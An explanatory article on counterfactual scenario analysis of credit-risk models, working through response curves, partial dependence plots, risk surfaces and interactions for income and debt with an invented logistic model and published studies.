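# Counterfactual scenarios for credit risk: what varying income and debt shows about a machine-learning model

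## Credit models and the what-if question

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay, based on the information a lender has about them. Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring*, trace it back to 1941, when Durand published formulas that added up points for age, occupation, job stability and assets. Many lenders still use points, while others now use machine-learning models, which often predict default somewhat better but can't be read as a table of points.

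Scenario analysis is one way to examine a credit model. An analyst copies an application, changes the income or outstanding debt, runs the model on the copy and compares the two results. The altered copy is called a counterfactual scenario because it describes an applicant who does not exist. Analysts read the difference in results as a description of how the model works. Some also read it as a forecast of what would happen to a borrower whose income or debt really changed, which requires different evidence.

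### What an application model computes

An application model is the formula or program a lender runs when somebody applies for credit. Its inputs come from the application form and the applicant's credit history. Valdrighi and colleagues list occupation and income, personal details such as age and education, and financial records such as account balances, card use and past bill payments. The output is a probability of default, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the borrower is to fail to repay within a set period.

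The lender builds the model by labeling past loans as repaid or defaulted and fitting a function that separates the two groups. It knows these outcomes only for applicants it accepted, so the model's estimates for the kind of applicant the lender usually refuses are based on little evidence. A scenario can easily produce an applicant of that kind.

The lender refuses a loan if the probability of default is above a cut-off. Machine-learning software commonly sets the cut-off at 0.5, but a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one has reason to set it much lower. In practice, lenders also consider other factors, such as how much money they would have at stake.

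Many credit models calculate on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds. In logistic regression, the standard statistical model in the field, the log-odds is a constant plus the sum of each input times its coefficient. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts a log-odds of z back into a probability.

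Equal changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in probability. Going from −5 to −4 raises the risk from 0.7 to 1.8 percent, while going from −2 to −1 raises it from 12 to 27 percent. So the same edit can look trivial for a safe applicant and drastic for a doubtful one, even when it adds the same amount to both applicants' log-odds.

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, will serve as the running example:

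log-odds = −2 − 0.02 × income + 3 × (debt / income)

Income is yearly and debt is the total amount outstanding, both in thousands of euros. The lender refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 0.15. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 has log-odds of −2 − 0.8 + 1.5 = −1.3, which gives a predicted risk of 0.214, so the lender refuses. The applicant's log-odds are 0.43 above the cut-off, which is about −1.73 on the same scale.

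No lender estimated these coefficients, but they have the signs one would expect. Because the formula is given, anyone can compare what a scenario suggests about the model with what the model computes. Income enters the formula twice, once on its own and once as the denominator of the debt-to-income ratio. The ratio is a derived input, meaning one computed from other inputs, and real credit data contain many of these.

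### Scorecards and black boxes

The traditional credit model is the scorecard, a table that assigns points to each band of each input. An analyst divides each input, such as income, into bands and computes a weight of evidence for each band. This weight is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band, divided by the share of all bad borrowers who do. The analyst then fits a logistic regression to the weights and rescales the result into whole points.

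Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from Give Me Some Credit, a public set of 150,000 borrower records. They left out age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, and scaled the points so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting). A decision-tree algorithm set the bands for one scorecard, and they set the bands for the other by hand.

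On the card with algorithmic bands, a monthly income of up to 3,332.5 subtracts 5 points and an income of 10,284 or more adds 6. That 11-point range is enough to multiply the odds of repayment by about 1.5. Points for the share of available credit already in use run from 27 down to −28, a 55-point range that changes the odds nearly sevenfold. Readers can see from the table, without scoring any applicants, that income has a fairly small effect on this card's scores.

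The table also shows how many points any particular change adds or removes. A rise in monthly income from 3,000 to 4,000 adds 2 points on this card for any applicant, before counting any change in the debt ratio. The hand-made card adds 1 point for the same rise, though both cards come from the same data. Leaving income blank earns 3 points on the card with algorithmic bands, more than stating an income of 7,000, because borrowers with no recorded income defaulted less often than average. Someone who tries only a few sensible incomes, instead of reading the card, will miss this.

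Machine-learning models have no such table. The kind most relevant to credit is gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants into groups by a series of threshold tests, such as whether income is below one value or card use is above another, and gives each group a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up the numbers an applicant receives from all of them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) observes that with hundreds of trees, the lender has no list of coefficients to hand to a regulator.

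In a tree model, a test on income can sit below a test on payment history, so the same raise may lower one applicant's predicted risk and leave another's unchanged. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the relation between use of available credit and risk in boosted trees can likewise vary with payment history and the age of the credit file. A neural network mixes the inputs even more thoroughly, passing them through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function, so no single weight gives the effect of income.

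This is why analysts call these models black boxes and query them. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues compared a scorecard with several machine-learning models on one data set. They could read the effect of an input in the scorecard directly from its points. For the other models, they had to change the input, score the application again and plot the results as a response curve, which shows one applicant's predicted risk against one input.

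How much accuracy a lender gains by giving up the table depends on the data. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. Bücker and colleagues found only a slight advantage over their scorecard, and their best model was itself a logistic regression that used curves instead of straight lines.

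Logistic scorecards remain the default in regulated retail lending, but black-box models are also well established. In 2025 the European Central Bank's supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, chosen from those that had reported using AI. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2025) reports that ten used it for credit scoring, mostly alongside older tools. According to Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, the credit models were mainly built on decision trees, while neural networks were mainly used to detect fraud. None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment. This helps scenario analysis, because a frozen model is a fixed function, so any difference between two runs comes from the edited input.

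### Which data contain income and debt

Nobody can vary an input that the model does not have, and several of the best-known credit data sets have no income.

LendingClub, an American online lender, records both income and debt. Its investor documentation, *Select Auction Listings*, defines a field for the borrower's stated annual income and separate fields for the total balance on all accounts, the balance excluding mortgages and the balance on revolving credit. It also defines a debt-to-income ratio, which divides monthly debt payments, excluding the mortgage, by stated monthly income. R Documentation's *Lending Club data* lists the same main fields for the public file of past loans.

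Not every version of that file is suitable, however. *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024) keeps 1,347,681 completed loans issued between 2007 and 2018, with only some of the information available at application. It includes income and the debt ratio but not the balances, so a model trained on it responds to debt only through the ratio.

Give Me Some Credit, which comes from a 2011 prediction contest, has a similar limit. The data dictionary at OpenML (2023), a public repository, lists monthly income, the share of available credit in use, and a debt ratio, but not the amount owed. To ask what happens if a borrower owes 5,000 less, an analyst must first work out how that changes the two ratios. The debt ratio divides monthly debt payments, alimony and living costs by gross income, so it also differs from the debt / income of the running example, which divides the whole debt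 by a year's income.

Income is missing for 29,731 of the 150,000 borrowers in that file, but the debt ratio is never missing. So for about a fifth of the records, the ratio cannot be payments divided by recorded income, and an analyst who changes income has no sound way to update the ratio.

The HELOC home-equity data set contains debt measures but no income. FICO, the company behind the most familiar American credit score, released it for a contest in explainable machine learning. It covers 10,459 applicants for credit lines secured on their homes, with 23 inputs. The field list in OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) includes the burden of revolving and of instalment debt and the number of accounts that carry a balance, but no salary or earnings. The original file uses the values −7, −8 and −9 as codes for missing information, which must not be treated as amounts when a scenario lowers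 an input through its range.

American credit-bureau scores have the same gap. myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores* states that the scores ignore salary, occupation and employment history, though lenders may consider these separately. Changing an applicant's salary would therefore leave the FICO score unchanged, but it could still change the lender's decision. Debt, however, does affect scores. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reports that amounts owed account for about 30 percent of the variation in conventional scores and 49 percent in the paper's own model, a neural network combined with boosted trees and trained on 79 items from credit reports.

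A predicted risk of 0.2 also means different things in models trained on different data sets. In Give Me Some Credit, default means falling more than 90 days behind on a payment, and 6.7 percent of the borrowers in Poretschkin and Naeven's training data had done so. The HELOC data use a similar definition over 24 months, but the share is 52 percent. A cut-off of 0.15 would be workable for Give Me Some Credit but would refuse most applicants in the HELOC data.

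### Three questions in the same words

Someone who asks "what if this applicant earned more?" may want to know how the score would change, what would reverse the refusal, or what would happen to the borrower. The first two questions concern only the model, and research on what-if software already separates them. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, distinguish sensitivity analysis, in which the user changes inputs and watches the output, from goal seeking, in which the user chooses the output and looks for inputs that produce it.

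Sensitivity analysis of the refused applicant means finding the probability of default the model returns if income is 45 instead of 40. Running the model once more gives the exact answer.

Goal seeking starts from the decision. The lender accepts at 0.15 or below, so the analyst looks for an income and a debt that bring this applicant's 0.214 down to that level. Usually many combinations work, through more income, less debt or some of each, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. The common rule is to prefer the smallest change, but this requires a way to compare a thousand euros of income with a thousand euros of debt.

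Whether a borrower would be more likely to repay if they really came to earn 45 is a causal question. Running the model again cannot answer it, because the lender fitted the model to differences between people who had different incomes when they applied, while the question is about a change in one person's income. Answering it takes evidence about borrowers whose incomes did change.

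## Varying one input: how predicted risk responds to income or to debt

Changing one input once shows the predicted risk at two values, but not at the values between or beyond them. If the risk stays the same when income goes from 40 to 45, income may have little effect on the model's predictions, or the applicant's income may still be just below a value at which the risk drops. Analysts therefore usually calculate the risk across a range of values and plot the results as a curve.

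### Building a response curve

The analyst picks an applicant, an input to vary and a list of values to try, called the grid. The model scores one copy of the application for each value, with the other fields unchanged. Plotting the predicted risks against the grid values gives the response curve.

In symbols, let f be the model, v the value in the chosen field and rᵢ everything else in the application of applicant i. The response curve of that applicant is

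fᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

with v running through the grid. Bücker and colleagues use the name ceteris paribus profile, after the Latin for "other things equal". Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call it an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve.

When inputs depend on each other, varying one with "other things equal" requires choosing what to hold fixed. The model in the running example uses income and the ratio of debt to income. The figures below keep debt fixed and recompute the ratio whenever income changes.

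*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the American bank Wells Fargo, trims the extremes of the input, typically 1 percent of the data, and then places the grid values at quantiles, so that about the same number of borrowers fall between each pair of neighbouring values. Goldstein and colleagues use the values that occur in the data as their grid and mark each person's actual value with a dot. The dot is the only point on the curve that describes a real case, and the other points are predictions for hypothetical applicants, some of whom may be unlike anyone in the data.

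It also helps to write down the expected direction of each effect before plotting anything. For the Give Me Some Credit data, Poretschkin and Naeven specified that risk should fall with income and rise with the debt ratio and the number of open loans, but they exempted borrowers with no loans from the last rule.

The table below shows the debt curve for the refused applicant of the running example, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 20. The last column shows the curve for a second applicant, who earns 80.

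| Debt (thousand euros) | Log-odds, income 40 | Predicted risk, income 40 | Predicted risk, income 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.80 | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| 10 | −2.05 | 0.114 | 0.038 |
| 20 | −1.30 | 0.214 | 0.055 |
| 30 | −0.55 | 0.366 | 0.078 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.109 |

With debt held at 20, the refused applicant's predicted risk falls from 0.354 at an income of 30 to 0.214 at 40, 0.142 at 50 and 0.100 at 60.

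### Equal steps with unequal effects

Each extra 10 of debt adds 3 × 10 / 40 = 0.75 to the refused applicant's log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.1. The increase in probability varies because the formula that turns log-odds into a probability is S-shaped, nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest at a probability of 0.5. The first 10 of debt adds 5.7 percentage points, the next 10 adds 10.0 and the 10 after that adds 15.2. Going from a debt of 30 to 40 adds 18.4 points, but going from 40 to 50 adds 17.1 because the probability is then past 0.5.

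The income curve also bends because, with debt fixed at 20, each equal rise in income reduces the debt-to-income ratio by less than the one before. Raising income from 30 to 40 lowers the log-odds by 0.7, from 40 to 50 by 0.5, and from 50 to 60 by 0.4. The S-shape flattens the curve further as the risk approaches zero. The three steps lower the predicted risk by 14.0, 7.2 and 4.2 points.

The slope of the curve at any point combines the two effects:

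slope of the risk = p × (1 − p) × slope of the log-odds

At an income of 40, the log-odds fall by 0.0575 per thousand euros and p × (1 − p) is 0.168, so another thousand euros lowers the risk by about one percentage point. The same increase lowers it by two points at an income of 30 and by a third of a point at 60. The one-point effect therefore applies only to this applicant at an income near 40.

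Slopes are also less accurate over larger changes. At a debt of 20 thousand euros, the refused applicant's risk rises by 1.26 points per thousand euros. At that rate, a further 10 thousand euros of debt would raise the risk by 12.6 points, but the model gives a rise of 15.2. When the model is available, scoring the application at the new value is easier and gives the exact result.

### Why trees draw staircases

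The running example has a smooth formula, so any change in income changes the risk at least a little. A decision tree predicts the same risk for two incomes on the same side of its thresholds, so its response curve has flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A boosted model adds up many trees, so its curve has more and smaller steps.

The risk predicted by a scorecard also changes in steps, and the card's table shows where they are. Bücker and colleagues print the card they built for the HELOC home-equity data. One of its inputs is the balance on revolving credit as a percentage of the credit limit. An applicant above 59.4 percent loses 13 points, one between 26.3 and 59.4 percent loses 3, and one below 26.3 percent gains 8. Lowering the balance from 60 percent to 59 therefore adds 10 points, which on this card multiplies the odds of repayment by about 1.4, while lowering it further to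 27 percent adds none.

Testing only a drop in this card's balance from 55 percent to 35 would suggest that card debt has no effect on predicted risk, while testing only a drop from 62 to 58 would suggest a very large effect. Each result is correct for its scenario but misleading about the model as a whole. A coarse grid creates a different problem. If one grid value lies on each side of a jump and the software joins them with a line, the plot shows a gentle slope where the prediction changes abruptly. An analyst who can open the model can avoid this by listing the thresholds in its trees and placing grid values just below and just above each one.

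How rough the staircase looks depends on the model and the amount of data. According to Hu and colleagues, curves from boosted trees and from random forests (averages of many deep trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) can be jumpy enough to mask the underlying relationship, though they get smoother as the data set grows. Neural networks produce smoother curves, but they can smooth over a real, abrupt change in risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) plots individual curves and their average for boosted-tree models of LendingClub loans and Taiwanese credit-card accounts, and these plots have step-like segments and small local wiggles. A scenario that changes income or debt slightly can land on one of those wiggles, and its result then reflects an accident of the fit more than a pattern in the model.

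### From one applicant to the average

One curve describes the model's treatment of one applicant. Somebody reviewing the whole model wants to know about all of them, and thousands of curves on one plot are hard to read. The usual solution is the average response curve, or partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001 in the same paper as gradient boosting machines. With N applicants, its height at the value v is

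average(v) = (1/N) × [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, r_N)]

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes the computation as a short loop. The analyst copies the data set, sets the chosen column to one grid value in every row, scores the copy and averages the predictions, then repeats this for the next value. With 1,000 applicants and 20 grid values, the model makes 20,000 predictions.

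If a model adds up one function per input, the average curve for an input shows how every applicant's prediction responds to it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, prove that this curve equals the input's own function plus a constant, even when the inputs are strongly correlated. A logistic regression with separate terms for income and debt is such a model on the log-odds scale, so its average log-odds curve for debt is a straight line whose slope is the debt coefficient, and every applicant's curve is parallel to it.

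The running example is not additive in this way, because extra debt raises predicted risk more when income is low. Suppose the lender has just two applicants, both with a debt of 20, one earning 40 and the other 80. Increasing both debts to 40 raises the first applicant's predicted risk from 0.21 to 0.55 and the second's from 0.055 to 0.11. The average rises from 0.13 to 0.33, an increase about four times the second applicant's and 0.14 smaller than the first's. The lender refuses the first applicant at both debts and accepts the second at both, but the average crosses the cut-off of 0.15, which wrongly suggests that the extra debt turns an acceptance into a refusal.

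The average also depends on the scale used. Averaging the two applicants' log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives 0.11 at a debt of 20 and 0.28 at a debt of 40, instead of 0.13 and 0.33. Both calculations are legitimate, and published plots use both scales, so readers need to check the vertical axis before comparing two average curves.

An average curve can hide an effect almost completely. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 observations from a formula in which one input raised the outcome steeply when another variable was zero or more, and lowered it just as steeply when that variable was negative. They fitted boosted trees to the data, and the average curve for the input was nearly flat, although the individual curves all rose or fell. Friedman had warned that the average is a useful summary only if the input's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other inputs.

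A milder version of this cancellation appears in real lending data. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), another paper from Wells Fargo researchers, examines a boosted model of mortgage default. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the value of the house) had weaker effects for borrowers who were up to date with their payments than for those who had already fallen behind. Borrowers who were up to date are by far the larger group, so the average curve for all accounts lies very close to theirs, and the borrowers most likely to default barely affect its shape.

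Goldstein and colleagues suggest two further plots that bring such differences out. A centred curve subtracts the applicant's predicted risk at a reference value v*, often the smallest value in the data:

centred curve(v) = f(v, rᵢ) − f(v*, rᵢ)

All the curves then start from zero and show only the change. In the running example, with zero debt as the reference, the curve of the applicant earning 40 has risen by 0.31 at a debt of 30, and that of the applicant earning 80 has risen by 0.05. The other plot shows each curve's slope instead of its height. If the input has the same effect for everybody, all the slopes lie on a single line, and where they spread out, the effect depends on something else in the application.

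Goldstein and colleagues tried both plots on house prices in the Boston area, where the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat. The centred curves rose for some districts and fell for others, with differences of up to about 14 percent of the range of prices. The slopes were close to zero for ages below about 60, and above that some were positive and others negative.

The same test can be applied to a credit model, but parallel curves indicate a common effect only on the scale on which the model adds up its inputs. If the model adds the same amount to the log-odds of a safe and a doubtful applicant, their curves spread apart on a plot of probabilities but stay parallel on a plot of log-odds. In the running example, the two applicants' curves diverge on both scales, since the log-odds rises by 0.075 per thousand euros of debt for one and by 0.0375 for the other.

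### What published curves look like

Published curves of predicted risk against debt mostly rise, as a lender would expect, but seldom in a straight line. The mortgage model in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models* used 50 inputs and one million accounts, which the bank altered to keep them confidential. On the log-odds scale, average predicted risk rose with the loan balance, most sharply near a balance of zero. It also rose with the loan-to-value ratio, steeply between about 80 and 120 percent, where the debt reaches and then exceeds the value of the house.

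Neural networks trained on mortgage data respond in the same direction. In *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016), the predicted probability of falling behind rises with the outstanding balance, and for very large loans it is appreciable even among borrowers with high credit scores. In *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020), the predicted probability of default rises with the loan-to-value ratio and falls with the credit score. The paper cautions that its estimates of how two inputs act together can be volatile because only 0.1 percent of its mortgage records are defaults.

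In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, Kündig and Sigrist (2024) found that predicted risk rose roughly in a straight line as the debt-to-income ratio went from 20 to 50 percent, and hardly changed outside that range. The ratio is the borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income at the time of the loan. Their model combined boosted trees with a component for regional and yearly shocks, and was trained on 538,942 American mortgages from the agency Freddie Mac, of which 35,923 defaulted. Moving a borrower's ratio from 10 to 18 percent would therefore barely change the predicted risk, while moving it from 30 to 38 percent would clearly raise it.

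Comparing models is a good way to check how much of a curve's shape comes from the data and how much from the method. In 2020, Bücker and colleagues trained on 7,844 applicants from the HELOC data and compared the scorecard with a boosted model, a support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest gap between two groups) and a logistic regression with smooth curves in place of straight lines. The data don't include income, so they plotted predicted risk against an external credit-risk score, the most important input in the boosted model.

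The scorecard gives −11 points for an external score up to 67, −2 up to 72, 5 up to 81 and 14 above that. The 25-point difference between the lowest and highest bands multiplies the odds of repayment by about 2.4. The average curves of the machine-learning models were generally smoother than these four steps. In three of the four models, the risk moved in only one direction as the score rose, while the boosted model's curve reversed direction at the edges. Bücker and colleagues leave two explanations open, because the curve alone cannot show whether the boosted model found a relationship that the others missed or fitted too closely to the few applicants with extreme scores.

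Hu and colleagues used average curves to check a simpler model against a more complex one on data from 2.5 million car loans, with default defined as 120 days past due. The simpler model was a logistic regression in which the bank's developers had chosen the shape of each input's effect by hand. For one input they had chosen a line with several bends, and the average curve of the more complex model, a boosted model, was fairly close to it. For another they had assumed a straight line, but the boosted model's curve fell and then rose once the input went above zero. Hu and colleagues saw this as a good reason to question the straight line. They also compared the boosted model with a random forest on how risk changes in the months after the prediction date. The two curves agreed in broad outline but differed in detail, which Hu and colleagues say can happen especially when inputs are correlated.

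Models that predict about equally well can still respond differently to the same input. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022), also from Wells Fargo researchers, fitted four models to one million home loans to predict bankruptcy, long delinquency and similar problems. All four had an AUC between 0.851 and 0.858 on new loans. Three of them add up one curve per input and a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, so a reader can inspect each input's curve directly. One of these three had visibly stronger curves than the other two for the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the unemployment rate. Much of the gap arose because the models divided the same effect differently between the single-input curves and the terms for pairs.

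The same paper tested the models on simulated data generated from a known formula. In one test, the true effect of an input was flat for all negative values, but the curve of a model made of flat steps ticked upwards there. This happened because the inputs were correlated and the model had attributed the effects of some inputs to another. A response curve drawn from that model would reproduce the false uptick exactly, because scenario analysis shows how the model behaves and cannot correct its errors.

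### Reading a threshold off the curve

Lenders and applicants often care more about where a curve crosses the cut-off than about its shape. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, used response curves to find that point. Their logistic regression, trained on LendingClub loans, predicted default with 85 percent accuracy. They picked fifteen customers at random, six of whom the model had approved and nine of whom it had refused. For each input, a dashboard plotted the model's response with the other inputs held the same and marked the value at which the decision changed. The researchers could also type in new values and have the model assess the application again.

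One customer, called Evan, applied for 12,500 dollars over 60 months at 17.5 percent interest. He had a poor credit rating of E, five years in his job and a salary of 30,000 dollars. According to the dashboard, the model would have approved the loan if Evan had earned more than 42,000 dollars and the rest of his application had been the same.

The researchers call their plots partial dependence plots, a name that normally refers to the average curve. But a threshold for Evan has to come from Evan's own curve, because the average can cross the cut-off at a value that reverses nobody's decision, as it does for the two applicants in the running example. The researchers held the other inputs the same and rescored the edited application, which suggests that they used an individual curve. Because the other inputs stayed the same, the figure of 42,000 applies only to this loan, interest rate and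 credit rating. A customer with a rating of B would have a different threshold or none.

In a logistic regression where income has a single coefficient, predicted risk moves in only one direction as income rises, so it crosses the approval cut-off at most once. In a boosted model, predicted risk can cross the cut-off several times unless the developers constrain it to move in one direction. If a dashboard reports only the first crossing, an applicant who earns slightly more than that income could still be rejected.

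The refused applicant in the running example has one threshold for each input. With debt held at 20, the predicted risk falls to 0.15 when income rises 21 percent, from 40 to about 48.5. With income held at 40, the risk falls to 0.15 when debt drops 29 percent, from 20 to about 14.2.

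## Varying income and debt together

The two thresholds for the refused applicant, an income of 48.5 or a debt of 14.2, each apply when the other input is unchanged. Applicants often differ in both, and the effect of debt on a model's output may depend on income. An analyst can examine this dependence by varying both inputs at once.

### Reading a risk surface

The analyst lists some incomes and some debts, scores a copy of the application for every pair and arranges the predicted risks in a grid. Plotted with income on one axis and debt on the other, the grid becomes a surface whose height or colour is the risk. This is the grid for the running example, with the debt-to-income ratio recomputed in every cell:

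| Debt | Income 30 | Income 40 | Income 50 | Income 60 | Income 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.168 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.214 | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.599 | 0.366 | 0.231 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| 40 | 0.802 | 0.550 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.109 |

A contour joins all the points with the same predicted risk, as a contour on a map joins points of equal height. The most useful one here is at the cut-off of 0.15, which runs through a debt of 8.7 at an income of 30, 14.2 at 40, 21.1 at 50 and 29.3 at 60. The lender accepts everyone below the line and refuses everyone above it. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, can reach the line through a higher income, a lower debt or both. For example, an income of 44 with a debt of 16.8 is enough.

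The slope of a contour gives the extra debt that offsets a rise in income. Near an income of 40, an applicant on the cut-off line who earns another 1,000 euros can owe about 620 euros more at the same predicted risk. Near an income of 60, the amount is about 890 euros.

The shape of the contours also gives a clue to the model's formula. In a logistic regression with one coefficient for income and one for debt, the contours are parallel straight lines. If a model used only the ratio of debt to income, they would be straight lines fanning out from the corner where both are zero. The running example has an income term as well as the ratio, so its contours bend upwards. On the cut-off line, debt is 36 percent of income for someone earning 40 and 49 percent for someone earning 60. The contours of a tree model run in right-angled steps because each test in a tree splits the grid at one value of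 income or debt.

### Measuring the interaction

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the running example, increasing debt by 10 adds 0.75 to the log-odds at an income of 40, but only 0.375 at 80. The grid shows an interaction if moving between the same two debt values changes the log-odds by different amounts at different incomes. Bent contours alone do not prove an interaction, because adding a curved income effect to a curved debt effect also produces them.

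A real model has inputs besides income and debt, so analysts usually look at an average surface. They compute it like the average response curve, except that they set both columns to chosen values before scoring every applicant. With 20 values of each input and 1,000 applicants, that takes 400,000 predictions.

Friedman, who proposed the average curve, and Bogdan Popescu published a measure of interaction in 2008, the H-statistic. Let S(v, w) be the average surface at income v and debt w, and let A(v) and B(w) be the average curves for income and for debt. Shift each of the three so that its mean over the applicants is zero. Then

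H² = sum of [S(v, w) − A(v) − B(w)]² / sum of S(v, w)²

where both sums run over the applicants' actual pairs of income and debt. If the two effects simply add up, the bracket is always zero and so is H². The larger H² is, the more of the surface's variation comes from the interaction.

Suppose a lender has four applicants, one for each combination of income (40 or 80) and debt (20 or 40). On the log-odds scale, the sum of the two average curves differs from each applicant's value by 0.19, and H² is 0.03. On the probability scale, the difference is 7 percentage points and H² is 0.13. A reported H-statistic is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its scale and whether the software reports H or H².

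Even when H² is small, adding the effects of separate scenarios can lead to a different decision from the model's. Starting from an income of 40 and a debt of 20, raising income to 80 lowers the log-odds by 1.55, and raising debt to 40 adds 1.5. Adding both effects to the starting value gives a predicted risk of 0.21, at which the lender would refuse the applicant. When both changes are entered into the model together, the predicted risk is 0.11 and the lender accepts.

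Published surfaces for credit models are less common than published curves. *Grabit* (Sigrist and Hirnschall, 2019) includes two, for a model of lending to small Swiss firms. The data covered 850 loans to 141 firms, with about 50 inputs. The model combines boosted trees with a regression on days of delay, and its output is a "default potential" on a scale where 60 days late counts as default. The surfaces show how two inputs can act jointly, but the paper draws no conclusions about lending from them. Its plots for single inputs are easier to interpret. Firms with better ratings, better repayment records and more recent accounts had lower predicted risk, and three of the four curves were clearly non-linear.

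The sample would not have supported much more, because only 36 of the loans went unpaid, and they belonged to 14 firms. A surface with ten values on each axis has 100 cells, so one firm's unpaid loans could produce a bump that looks like an interaction. Sigrist and Hirnschall warn that tree models can be very uneven locally, for instance where they have adapted to an outlier.

They also describe a way to limit interactions in advance. A tree of depth T can hold interactions of order T − 1 at most. If every tree makes only a single test, the boosted model is a sum of one function per input, so income and debt cannot interact on the scale where the trees are added. The drawback is that the model also misses any real interactions in the data.

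### Inputs that depend on other inputs

The grid above updates the ratio whenever income or debt changes. Many models store the ratio as a separate field. If the analyst edits the income without updating the ratio, the refused applicant keeps a ratio of 0.5 at every income, and the log-odds becomes −0.5 − 0.02 × income. It then reaches the cut-off at an income of 61.7 instead of 48.5, so the applicant would need a raise of 54 percent instead of 21 percent.

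Both numbers are correct outputs of the model, but for different applicants. Someone who earns 61.7 with a ratio of 0.5 owes 30.9, so the version that doesn't update the ratio describes a person whose debt grew in step with income. That scenario may be worth running, since people often borrow more as they earn more, but it doesn't show what a raise alone would do to the score. Editing the debt field without updating the ratio is worse, because debt affects this model only through the ratio and the curve for debt would be flat.

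The solution is to edit only the basic quantities and have the software recompute everything that depends on them before each prediction. This requires a list of the dependent inputs, which can be long. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment*, a 2018 paper on LendingClub loans, adds several ratios that change with income, including the new loan's monthly repayment divided by monthly income and the revolving balance divided by income.

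Instalments follow from the terms of the loan. For a loan L at a monthly interest rate r over n months,

instalment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Evan, the LendingClub customer who asked for 12,500 dollars over 60 months at 17.5 percent, would pay about 314 dollars a month. A year of instalments would be 12.6 percent of his 30,000-dollar salary, or 9.0 percent of the 42,000-dollar salary at which the dashboard showed an approval. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) includes a small decision tree, trained on LendingClub data, that splits on this percentage in two places. If an analyst changed the salary given to such a tree without recalculating the percentage, the applicant would not cross either split.

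Repaying debt lowers credit utilisation, the balance on cards and credit lines divided by their limits, only if the debt is on a card or credit line. An applicant with a balance of 6,000 and limits of 10,000 uses 60 percent. Repaying 2,000 of that balance lowers utilisation to 40 percent, but repaying 2,000 of a car loan leaves it at 60, since instalment loans don't count. Closing an unused card with a limit of 4,000 would raise it from 60 to 100 percent, although the applicant owes no more. A scenario described only as "2,000 less debt" is therefore incomplete for a model that uses credit utilisation as an input.

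*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) codes such rules directly. It converts the Give Me Some Credit data into yes-or-no inputs, such as whether utilisation is at least 50 percent and whether it is at least 70 percent. Constraints link the utilisation inputs, because nobody can be above 70 percent and below 50. The income inputs have a similar constraint and may only move upwards.

External scores are harder to update because the lender lacks the formula. Oracle's *A.2.1 Applicant Details / Debt Ratios*, part of the manual for its lending software, defines debt ratios that the software can compute from balances and limits in the credit report, whereas the credit bureau supplies the FICO score already calculated. The score ignores salary but depends heavily on the amount owed, so leaving it unchanged is right for an income scenario but omits part of the effect in a debt scenario. The lender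 can run the debt scenario twice, once with the old score and once with the score raised by as much as seems reasonable, and report the range.

*Counterfactual Business Scenarios*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library Shapash, which explains models, trains a random forest on synthetic borrowers and examines the borrower with the highest predicted risk, 0.843. Cutting the loan by 20 percent lowers the risk to 0.700, and raising income by 20 percent lowers it to 0.713. A "credit repair" scenario, which adds 40 points to the credit score and removes one late payment, lowers it to 0.740. Combining all three scenarios lowers it to 0.437.

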